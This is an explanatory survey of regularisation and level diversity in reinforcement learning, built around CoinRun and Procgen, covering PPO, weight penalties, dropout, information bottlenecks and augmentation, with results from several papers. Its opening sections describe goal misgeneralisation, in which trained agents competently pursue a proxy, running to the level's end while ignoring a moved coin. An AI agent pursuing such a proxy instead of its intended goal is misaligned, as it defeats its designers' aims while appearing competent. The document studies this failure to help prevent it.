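# Regularisation, environment diversity and the features that reinforcement-learning policies rely on

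## The CoinRun game and two ways of testing an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number for how well it did, and changes to earn more. Researchers use CoinRun, a small platform game in which the agent must reach a coin, to study how far such training carries over to new situations. With enough training, the agent finishes levels it has never seen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to test whether their agent had learned to fetch it. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

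The agent was rewarded if and only if it collected the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out in discussing the same example, so the reward was not at fault. The problem was that the agent never had to distinguish the coin from its location in the training levels. Researchers call the outcome goal misgeneralisation. Two remedies seem plausible because they already help agents that do badly on new levels: regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages complex or over-specific solutions, and more varied training levels. Whether either helps when the coin is moved depends on how the game works and on what exactly a test varies.

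### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun because the most common benchmarks at the time used the same environment for training and testing, so an agent could get a high score from memory. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the agent collects the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 time steps. An agent playing optimally needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.

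A program generates each level procedurally from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices in the level. There are about four billion seeds, so researchers can use separate sets of levels for training and testing. The seed determines how hard the level is (on a scale of one to three), how many sections it has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear, but not which side the coin is on. The agent sees the level as a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on its character, so the coin may be out of view until the character gets near it. A policy that heads right is therefore useful even before the coin is visible.

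CoinRun later became the first of sixteen games in Procgen, a benchmark that OpenAI released the same year. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the benchmark. Every game has a level generator, and all sixteen share one set of fifteen actions and one picture size, so the same training code runs on each of them. To measure generalisation, Procgen's protocol is to train an agent on 500 levels in hard mode, or 200 in easy mode, and test it on the generator's full range. CoinRun also became harder in Procgen, which leaves out the two small squares that showed the character's speed in a corner of the picture.

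To find the score trivially achievable in each Procgen game, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked. For CoinRun, they set this score at 5 out of a maximum of 10. The coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns reward, so a policy that can't see the coin must still reach it in roughly half of all levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

### How training changes the agent

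The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its actions. In these experiments it is a neural network that takes in the picture and gives a probability for each possible action. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, with later rewards counted slightly less. The CoinRun experiments multiply a reward by 0.999 for each step before the agent receives it, so a coin reached after 50 steps keeps about 95 per cent of its value and one reached after 500 steps about 61 per cent. Reaching the coin sooner therefore increases the return, but far less than surviving to reach it does.

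The CoinRun results described here all come from agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It works in rounds:

1. The current policy plays for a while, and the program records what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
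2. For each recorded action the program estimates the advantage, A, which is how much better things turned out after that action than the agent had reason to expect beforehand.
3. The program adjusts the network's weights so that actions with a positive A become more probable and actions with a negative A less probable. It goes over the same recording several times and then discards it.

Going over a recording several times saves data, but it can push the policy much too far on the evidence of a few lucky jumps. PPO guards against this with a limit. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. For each recorded action, the quantity that training tries to increase is

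min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the policy used to jump with probability 0.30 in front of a certain saw, and that jumping went well. Training gains by raising that probability as far as 0.36, where r reaches 1.2, and gains nothing by raising it further in the same round. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: if an update moves the probability in the wrong direction, the loss counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

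To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, the algorithm uses a second learned function, the critic, which estimates from a picture how much return the agent will collect from there on. The policy, which chooses the actions, is also called the actor. In its basic form, the advantage is the reward collected over a stretch of play, plus the critic's estimate at the end of the stretch, minus its estimate at the start. If the critic's estimate before a jump is 7 and the agent goes on to collect a coin worth 10, the jump gets an advantage of about 3. In the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor and critic share the layers that process the picture but have separate layers on top, so they can come to depend on different features of a level.

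The agent receives no information in this procedure about why a reward arrived. It receives a number when the character touches the coin, and every action on the way there gets credit. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the level, beside the wall that closes it, so the character touches the coin and reaches the end at the same moment. A network that responds to the coin and a network that responds to the end of the level would therefore both be rewarded.

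### New levels, or a moved coin

CoinRun's designers intended it for one test, in which an agent trains on some levels and then plays others from the same generator without further learning. The generalisation gap is the return on training levels minus the return on unseen levels. When Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained one type of network on 500 levels, it scored 99.2 out of 100 on those levels and 80.3 on unseen ones, a gap of about 19 points. The same type of network, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, scored 98.1 in training and 98.3 on the test, so it showed no gap.

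The other test changes the level generator. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the right-hand end, as usual, and then placed it at a random reachable spot. Return alone is a poor measure here because it does not distinguish an agent that dies on the way to the coin from one that runs past it. The researchers therefore counted two outcomes separately. The first was dying or getting stuck, which is a failure of capability, and they measured how often it happened on levels like those used in training. The second was missing the moved coin but still reaching the end of the level, which shows that the agent is skilled but uses its skill for something other than getting the coin. Because an agent may also touch the coin by accident, they worked out a baseline for how often a policy would touch a coin it could not see.

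A perfect result on unseen levels is no evidence that an agent will go to the coin when it is moved. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that goes to the coin and an agent that goes to the end of the level will both get a perfect result, provided they survive every obstacle.

| Where the coin lies | What the agent follows | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | The coin | It collects the coin at the end | 10 |
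| At the end | The end of the level | It collects the coin at the end | 10 |
| Elsewhere | The coin | It collects the coin where it lies | 10 |
| Elsewhere | The end of the level | It passes the coin and time runs out | 0 |

The two agents earn the same reward in every level where the coin lies at the end, so their averages are equal over any set of such levels, whether it contains 500 or four billion and whether or not the agents trained on them. Both have a generalisation gap of zero. Their rewards differ only when the coin lies elsewhere, and the original generator never makes such a level. The zero in the table assumes that the agent does not run into the coin by accident on its way to the end. A website also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, which accompanies a paper by DeepMind researchers, has videos of an agent that dodges monsters and obstacles, goes to the end, and gets no reward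 when the episode times out.

Testing on unseen levels exposes any wrong rule that fails on some of the levels the generator can produce. A policy that had memorised button presses for its training levels would fail the test, and so would one that ran right without looking for saws. The test cannot expose the wrong rule "go to the end of the level", because that rule works on every level the generator can produce.

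### Proxies and distinguishing levels

The intended goal is what the agent is rewarded for, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. A proxy is something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not later. The end of the level and the tall wall there are both proxies for the coin. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal.

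This definition depends heavily on the word "competent", which the two papers that established the term "goal misgeneralisation" treat differently. Langosco and colleagues compare how well the agent's path is explained by the pursuit of some kind of reward and by a mechanical rule with no goal. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and its paths are more probable on average under the first explanation. They could calculate this in a small grid world, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and in CoinRun they relied on counting outcomes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the videos, adds the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, in the sense that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. An agent that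 could not reach a coin in mid-level even if it tried would fail this requirement, because its problem is one of capability. Both definitions concern behaviour, and neither requires the network to contain a goal in any inner sense.

Langosco and colleagues also give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. A proxy must be correlated with the reward in training but not afterwards, and the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work on new levels. The two tests are therefore not independent. Goal misgeneralisation is noticeable only in an agent that plays well on unseen levels, because an agent that fails on them will also mostly die or get stuck when the coin is moved, which reveals little about its goal. Procgen agents need at most 10,000 training levels to close the generalisation gap, and Langosco and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000.

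More recently, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, classified the levels themselves by whether training in them could ever discourage the proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best at pursuing the proxy is also best at pursuing the intended goal, so an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best at pursuing the proxy earns clearly less reward than the best policy for the intended goal. Moving the coin usually produces a distinguishing level, but not if the coin lands on the only path to the end, because an agent heading for the end then collects it anyway.

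α is the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution. Ordinary CoinRun has α = 0. If the coin's position makes one training level in fifty distinguishing, α is 2 per cent.

### Where regularisation and diversity act

Whenever α is zero, at least two policies fit the training levels equally well, so something other than reward must determine which one training produces. Shah and colleagues name chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Regularisation deliberately changes this bias. With a weight penalty, for instance, training maximises return minus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two policies have equal returns, training then favours the one with smaller weights. That may be the policy that follows the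 coin or the one that follows the end of the level, because the penalty does not depend on the coin's position.

Diversity of the right kind changes which solutions fit the training levels. Once some levels distinguish running to the end from following the coin, an agent that runs to the end loses reward in them and no longer fits the training levels as well as an agent that follows the coin. Regularisation instead changes which solution training favours among those that fit.

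Procgen's levels already vary in layout, obstacles and appearance, but Langosco and colleagues remark that preventing goal misgeneralisation takes "diversity of a different sort". Another hundred thousand levels with the coin at the end would make an agent better at reaching the end, but would leave α at zero.

Much of the evidence for regularisation comes from this same setting. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom used it in deep reinforcement learning because it brings no visible benefit when an agent trains and tests on the same levels. Using separate test levels, they found that weight penalties and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, both narrow the generalisation gap. Every level in those experiments had its coin at the far right, so the results show that agents got better at completing unfamiliar levels, but can't distinguish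 an agent that followed the coin from one that headed for the end of the level.

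## What weight penalties, dropout and information bottlenecks do on unseen levels

Cobbe and colleagues report that CoinRun episodes last about 100 time steps on average, so an agent that trains on 500 levels for 256 million steps attempts each level roughly 5,000 times. With that much practice, a network can memorise individual levels, which regularisation is meant to make harder. Memorising helps to explain how the network can score 99 on its training levels and only 80 on new ones.

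*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) divides methods for improving generalisation into those that change only the training algorithm and those that change the training environment. Weight penalties, dropout, batch normalisation and information bottlenecks change the algorithm. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones changes the environment, because the same choice by the agent no longer always has the same effect.

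### Weight penalties and dropout

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each unit responds to its inputs, so as to reduce a loss L. A weight penalty, also called L2 regularisation or weight decay, adds a cost to that loss:

L + (λ/2) × (sum of all squared weights).

The slope of the added term with respect to a single weight w is λw. In plain gradient descent with step size η, each update therefore becomes

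w ← (1 − ηλ) × w − η × (slope of L).

A weight penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. Because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, it also discourages the network from relying on a single input. If four inputs always have the same value, a weight of 2 on one of them has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on each, but the penalty is four times as large. A network that recognises a particular training level by a few odd pixels probably needs large weights on those pixels, so this way of earning reward incurs a large penalty.

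Dropout switches off units at random during training. If h is a unit's output and d the dropout probability, the next layer receives

b × h / (1 − d),

where b is 0 with probability d and 1 otherwise. With d at 0.1, a tenth of the units are silent at any moment and the rest send a signal about 11 per cent stronger, which keeps the average the same. Any unit may be missing, so the network does badly if it depends on a small group of them, and memorising becomes harder.

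In their 2019 experiments on 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues tried values of λ up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and dropout probabilities up to 0.25. The best values were 10⁻⁴ and 0.1, respectively. Because dropout slows learning, they trained the agents with dropout for 512 million steps and those with a weight penalty for 256 million. Dropout still narrowed the generalisation gap less than the weight penalty did.

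The paper shows these results as graphs and gives exact scores only for agents without added regularisation. On unseen levels, an agent trained on 500 levels scored about 18 points lower than one trained on an unlimited supply, which indicates how much room there was for improvement. Network design also mattered. An older network with three convolutional layers scored 97.9 on its 500 training levels but only 70.5 on unseen ones, about ten points below the score of the deeper network that Cobbe and colleagues used for the regularisation experiments.

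### Batch normalisation and randomness

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network. Training processes observations in batches, and for each signal x the method computes

g × (x − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + c,

where g and c are learned numbers. The same picture produces slightly different signals depending on which other pictures share its batch, and this noise has a regularising effect. In testing, a running average replaces the batch statistics. Cobbe and colleagues put batch normalisation after every convolutional layer and found a significant improvement on unseen levels.

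They also made the agent's behaviour more random, in two ways. One was a larger entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −(sum over actions of π(a|s) × log π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a given observation s. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. PPO usually adds a small multiple of H to the quantity it maximises, and the unmodified CoinRun agent already had a bonus with weight 0.01. The other way was to override the agent's chosen action with a random one, with a fixed probability at each step. An agent that has memorised a sequence of button presses then keeps finding itself in places where the sequence no longer works.

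The two methods of adding randomness gave similar improvements, and each improved generalisation more than any of the other methods. The comparison is not quite even, because the agents with more randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with a weight penalty trained for 256 million. The result may also depend on the game. Cobbe and colleagues expect less benefit where the environment is already highly random, and they cite earlier maze experiments in which random starting points and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent memorisation.

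Combining batch normalisation, a weight penalty and data augmentation (here, covering parts of the picture with coloured rectangles) worked only slightly better than using the best of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues infer that these methods may address similar causes of poor generalisation. They had little success adding a high entropy bonus or random actions to the other methods, and could not explain why.

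*An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (Song, Du and Jackson, 2019) gives some reason to doubt that the causes are the same. The study measured how closely the weight updates computed on the training levels agree with those computed on the test levels. Agents with closer agreement late in training tended to do better on the test levels. However, batch normalisation and random actions affected training differently: of the two, only batch normalisation changed the overall size of the weights. Random actions also narrowed the range of batch sizes that worked well. Settings tuned for one regulariser may therefore be wrong once another is added, which could explain some of the failed combinations.

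### The same methods in Atari games

CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same generator. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) sets a harder test with Atari games, many of which have several built-in modes. In Freeway, for example, a chicken must cross a busy road, and other modes have faster traffic or cars that change speed. The agents used DQN, in which a network estimates the future return of each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each agent trained on a game's default mode for 50 million frames and then played other modes without further learning. The regularised agents had both a weight penalty (λ = 10⁻⁴) and dropout (probability 0.05 in the convolutional layers and 0.1 in the layer after them).

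The table gives average scores over five runs for seven of the nine variants. For comparison, the last two columns give the score from repeating the single best action throughout and the score of an unregularised agent trained for 50 million frames on the variant itself.

| Variant | No regularisation | Weight penalty and dropout | One action repeated | Trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
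| Freeway, faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, faster traffic, harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Hero, later start | 82.1 | 116.8 | 75.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero, still later start | 33.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 192.6 | 753.6 |

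Regularisation raised the average in seven of the nine variants and lowered it in two, though the runs often differed widely. The largest relative gains were in Freeway with faster traffic, but a score of 5.8 there is barely better than that of an agent that presses a single button throughout, presumably "up". In those modes, regularisation may only have stopped the agent from unlearning a crude habit that works in every mode. Consistent with this, the unregularised agent's scores there rose early in training and then fell as it adapted to the default traffic, while the regularised agent's scores kept rising for most of training.

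Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation alone is not enough to make a policy trained in one game mode work in another, and that it helps most when the agent can keep learning. After another 50 million frames of training in the first Hero variant, agents that started from regularised weights averaged 4,105 points, while those that started from unregularised weights averaged 497. The regularised runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,193.

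### The information bottleneck

A weight penalty limits the size of the weights, while an information bottleneck limits how much information about its input the network can pass on. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) adapted the bottleneck to actor-critic agents in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. Their network encodes the observation s as a list of numbers z and chooses an action a from z alone. It samples each number in z from a normal distribution whose mean μ and spread σ it computes from s. The rest of the network can't reliably distinguish two observations whose distributions overlap.

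The code should contain as little as possible about the observation while still allowing good actions. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. With β_IB as the price of information, the aim is to minimise

−I(Z, A) + β_IB × I(S, Z).

A program can't calculate either term directly, so Igl and colleagues replace both.

The term I(Z, A) would be easy to handle in supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct label: training would raise the average log-probability of the correct label given the code. Reinforcement learning has no correct labels, but it has advantages. The usual policy gradient, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to increase return, is the average over play of

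(advantage of a in s) × (slope of log π(a|s)).

Supervised learning would give the same direction if each recorded action were a label and counted in proportion to its advantage. Igl and colleagues therefore treat play as a set of labelled examples in which a pair (s, a) has a weight proportional to

(how often the agent visits s) × π(a|s) × (advantage of a in s),

and they hold these weights fixed while working out the slope. Since advantages can be negative, the weights don't form a true probability distribution, and the step is better read as a motivation for the loss than as a strict proof. With the code placed between observation and action, the term becomes the average of −log q(a|z), where q(a|z) is the probability that the second part of the network gives to the action.

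For I(S, Z) there is an exact formula. It is the average over observations of KL( p(z|s) ‖ p(z) ), where KL is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, p(z|s) is the distribution of codes for one observation, and p(z) is the distribution of codes over all observations together. Finding p(z) would mean averaging over everything the agent might see. Igl and colleagues put a fixed distribution q(z) in its place, a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. The replacement is safe because

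average of KL( p(z|s) ‖ q(z) ) = I(S, Z) + KL( p(z) ‖ q(z) ),

and the last term is never negative. The quantity on the left is therefore at least as large as the true information, and pushing it down puts a ceiling on what the code can contain. The complete objective is to minimise the average of

−log q(a|z) + β_IB × KL( p(z|s) ‖ q(z) ).

For normal distributions, the KL term of each number in the code is ½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every observation, the term is zero and the number carries no information about what the agent sees. If some observation gives a μ of 2 and a σ of 0.1, the number identifies it quite precisely and the term is about 3.8. At the value of β_IB that worked best in CoinRun, 10⁻⁴, that adds about 0.00038 to the loss. The program writes each number as μ + σ × noise so that it can calculate how a change in μ or σ would affect the loss despite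 the random draw. The loss also includes the critic's error and an entropy bonus, as in ordinary PPO.

Igl and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help most at the start of training, when the agent has seen little beyond the beginning of each level and accidental correlations are common. They first tested this outside reinforcement learning, by training classifiers on artificial data. Two patterns indicated the correct class in the training data, but only one still did in the test data. Every classifier fitted the training data perfectly, but those with a bottleneck relied more on the lasting pattern than those with other regularisers, including when data were scarce. However, the misleading pattern was at a disadvantage because it came in many versions, each of which fitted only some of the examples. The end of a CoinRun level has no such disadvantage, because the coin is there in every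 training level.

They then trained agents to pass through up to three rooms in a grid world with a new random layout each time. Agents without a bottleneck solved fewer than 3 per cent of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. The agent with a bottleneck and the noise control described below solved 43 per cent of the two-room layouts and 21 per cent of the three-room layouts.

### Keeping noise out of data collection

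Dropout, batch normalisation and the bottleneck all inject noise into the network. In supervised learning the noise does not affect the data, because the data was collected beforehand. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data with the noisy network, and Igl and colleagues identify three resulting problems.

- **Bad actions during play.** If dropout happens to silence the units that respond to a saw, the character may run into it. The episode ends early, and the agent learns nothing about the rest of the level.
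- **Unreliable probability ratios.** Suppose the network gives a jump a probability of 0.30 with one set of units switched off and 0.45 with another. PPO's ratio of new to old probability is then 1.5 although no weight has changed. If the jump went well, the ratio is already beyond the limit of 1.2, so the jump contributes nothing to the update.
- **A noisy critic.** If noise moves the critic's estimate between 5 and 9 before the agent collects a coin worth 10, the same jump gets an advantage of anything from 5 to 1.

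Selective noise injection, the remedy that Igl and colleagues propose, uses noise only where it regularises. The agent plays without it, and the critic makes its estimates without it. Each update of the policy then mixes two gradients:

κ × (gradient without noise) + (1 − κ) × (gradient with noise),

where κ lies between 0 and 1. Both gradients use the same recorded play. The noise-free part keeps the probability ratios steady, and the noisy part keeps the regularising effect. For the bottleneck, suspending the noise means using the mean of the code instead of a random draw. For dropout, Igl and colleagues choose one random set of units to switch off and keep it for the whole round of play and updates. This still has some regularising effect, because the set changes from round to round.

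Igl and colleagues compared the methods in CoinRun by training agents on the same 500 levels and testing them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All agents in the main comparison had a weight penalty and data augmentation, and some had a further method on top. Most of these additions made the result worse. Batch normalisation did worst, although the best agent of Cobbe and colleagues had combined it with a weight penalty and augmentation. Igl and colleagues suspect that it interacts with the weight penalty. Halving all the weights of a layer changes nothing once batch normalisation has rescaled the layer's output, so the penalty can't restrain the network there in the usual way. Adding dropout also gave a worse result than the weight penalty and augmentation alone. Selective noise injection reduced the damage from dropout but did not produce an improvement over that baseline.

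Only the bottleneck with selective noise injection clearly beat the simpler agent. It did best with κ at 0.5, while dropout did best with κ at 1, where updates use no fresh noise. This is probably because dropout disturbed the policy's probabilities much more. When Igl and colleagues removed the weight penalty and augmentation, the bottleneck still sped up learning, but the score on unseen levels declined as training continued. The bottleneck alone therefore did not prevent overfitting in CoinRun. It did work alongside a weight penalty, which suggests that the two do different things and limits how far the idea of similar causes applies.

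This comparison used three training runs per agent, as did Cobbe and colleagues for their combined methods. The two papers disagree about batch normalisation, which is a reason not to treat any ranking of regularisers as settled.

### Reading a generalisation gap

An agent that plays equally badly on training levels and new ones has no generalisation gap, and a regulariser can close a gap by lowering the training score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore recommends comparing every score with what he calls the random floor, the score of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels.

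For each of eight Procgen games, Keshari trained six PPO agents on 200 easy levels and tested them on 100 others. The agents trained for 8 million steps, which is a small budget. He tested each agent under two rules for choosing actions. A sampled agent picks actions at random with the probabilities the policy assigns them, while a greedy agent always takes the most probable action.

| Game | Random floor, unseen levels | Greedy, unseen levels | Sampled, unseen levels | Sampled, training levels | Sampled gap |
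|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 3.57 | 5.72 | 5.74 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 0.60 | 5.93 | 7.48 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 0.45 | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |

Agents trained on CoinRun had almost no generalisation gap, but they played poorly. Each level gives a reward of 10 or 0, so a score of 5.72 means that agents sampling their actions reached the coin in about 57 per cent of unseen levels, against 33 per cent for random play. That score is only slightly above 5, Procgen's trivially achievable score for the game. When the same networks chose actions greedily, their results were statistically indistinguishable from random play.

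Greedy play can fail badly when no action is much more probable than the others. The agent always takes the action that narrowly leads, so it may keep repeating a failing move where random variation would eventually lead it to try another. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate it as the cause. He also tested whether the preferred movement loses because its probability is split among several buttons with the same effect. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons did not help, and in CoinRun it lowered the greedy score further. Greedy play did better than sampling in Fruitbot, another of the eight games, where greedy agents scored 25.79 on unseen levels and sampled agents 22.89.

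The rule for choosing actions at test time matters when comparing regularisers because an entropy bonus is designed to keep a policy's action probabilities spread out. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. All eleven that tested on unseen levels sampled their PPO-type agents' actions, nine of them without explicitly setting this in the test code. In six projects, including that of Igl and colleagues, the test score was a running average collected during training, not the score of a single finished agent. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong.

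His own CoinRun agents are not typical of well-trained ones, since they scored clearly below the original Procgen agents at the same number of steps. This is probably partly because he left out a common rescaling of rewards and ran only 16 copies of the game in parallel. His results do show that the gap between training and unseen levels is informative only when the scores are well above chance. In Heist, a longer run of 25 million steps raised the training score to 6.94 but left the score on unseen levels at 3.00, still no better than random play. A regulariser could have halved that gap by lowering the training score, without improving play on unseen levels.

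### Procgen results from 2026

Researchers still test regularisers on Procgen under much the same rules. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the easy setting. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the hard setting to test a penalty that favours simpler functions. Applied to the actor of a PPO agent, the penalty improved generalisation in all four games reported, which did not include CoinRun. It raised the final score in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and sped up learning in Jumper.

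Dropout has also done better than the early CoinRun results suggested. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes a correction for layers that behave differently in training and in use, such as dropout and batch normalisation. Agents with dropout and this correction beat the unregularised agent on both training and unseen Procgen levels. This supports the view of Igl and colleagues that unstable training caused part of dropout's poor record. The remaining gap between training and unseen levels was too small to show whether the correction itself improved generalisation. Overfitting was much stronger in a separate task, finding regions in images of tissue, where dropout with the correction raised the scores and reduced the gap.

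These papers differ in their games and difficulty settings, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Keshari's longer runs provide a recent reference for PPO without special regularisation. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the trivially achievable score and 1 is the maximum. After 25 million steps, agents scored 0.45 on training levels and 0.41 on unseen levels in StarPilot, 0.84 and 0.66 in Fruitbot, and 0.53 and −0.08 in Heist. Overfitting to 200 training levels is still severe in some games and slight in others.

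None of the regularisation tests in CoinRun moved the coin. Random actions can knock the character off its route, but they leave the coin at the end of the level, so α stays at zero. Lyle (2022) points out in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that testing on held-out data can't reveal how a system will cope with a change that its developer did not foresee and include. Cobbe and colleagues built a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to collect them all. They used it to study the number of training levels and did not test any regulariser there.

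## Variety in training levels that never moves the coin

Regularisation makes it harder for a network to memorise its training levels, while adding more levels makes memorising less useful. To find out how many levels that takes, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million in 256 million time steps. They repeated the experiment five times with newly generated sets and averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes. They ran it with both Nature-CNN, an older design with three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network they later used to test regularisation.

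| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

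Nature-CNN overfits heavily when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still slightly with 16,000. IMPALA-CNN needs far fewer levels, and when trained on 2,000 it does about as well on unseen levels as Nature-CNN trained on an unlimited supply. But with only 100 training levels, the two networks do equally badly on new ones, so the better design did not make up for the lack of variety. A wider and deeper version of IMPALA-CNN did better still, but Cobbe and colleagues noticed diminishing returns when they enlarged it further.

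### Why a memorised route stops paying

Suppose an agent has memorised the button presses that solve one level. If training draws on N levels equally often, this route earns reward in one episode out of N, or 1 per cent of episodes with 100 levels and about 0.006 per cent with 16,000. A skill such as jumping when a saw comes near earns reward in every level that has saws, however many levels there are. Each weight update averages over many episodes, so the pressure to learn the skill accumulates across levels, while the pressure to learn any single route shrinks as N grows. The agent also practises each route less as N grows. In the same training time, it attempts each of 100 levels more than 20,000 times, but each of 16,000 levels fewer than 200 times.

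More levels discourage memorised routes but not running to the right-hand end, which is useful in all of them.

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues show that training scores can be misleading without this kind of variety. They had agents play a fixed sequence of levels, in which completing a level moved them to the next and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to make progress, though they rarely got beyond the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in a random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

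The number of levels needed depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that had a deep network and a memory on RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99.2 in training and 87.5 on new mazes, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports the same trend in games with several agents, such as Capture the Flag. As the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000, the generalisation gap shrank substantially and training scores fell only slightly.

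### Changing the picture instead of the level

Data augmentation creates artificial variety by altering the picture before it reaches the network. It helps when new levels are hard to produce or when the available levels all look alike. Cobbe and colleagues used a modified form of Cutout, which covers several rectangular regions of each picture with random colours. They compare it to domain randomisation in robotics, where a robot is trained in simulation with many different colours and textures so that it will cope with the real world.

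Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, altered the whole picture. They placed an extra convolutional layer in front of the policy network, gave it random weights φ and drew new weights at every training iteration. If s is the original picture, the policy receives

ŝ = f(s; φ),

where f is the random layer. The layer combines each pixel with its immediate neighbours, so it changes colours and textures but leaves objects where they are. In about one iteration in ten the picture passes through unchanged, because training only on altered pictures can make learning difficult. Training also includes a feature-matching cost,

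‖h(f(s; φ)) − h(s)‖²,

where h is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. This cost is low if the network represents the altered and original pictures in the same way. At test time, the program passes each picture through ten random layers and averages the resulting action probabilities.

To see how much these methods help with unfamiliar scenery, Lee and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps on a single CoinRun level with one background, then changed only the background. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over three runs.

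| Added to PPO | Training background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 34.6 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25.3 |
| Weight penalty | 98.3 | 34.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 93.3 | 31.5 |
| Cutout | 100 | 41.9 |
| Random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random layer and feature matching | 100 | 78.1 |

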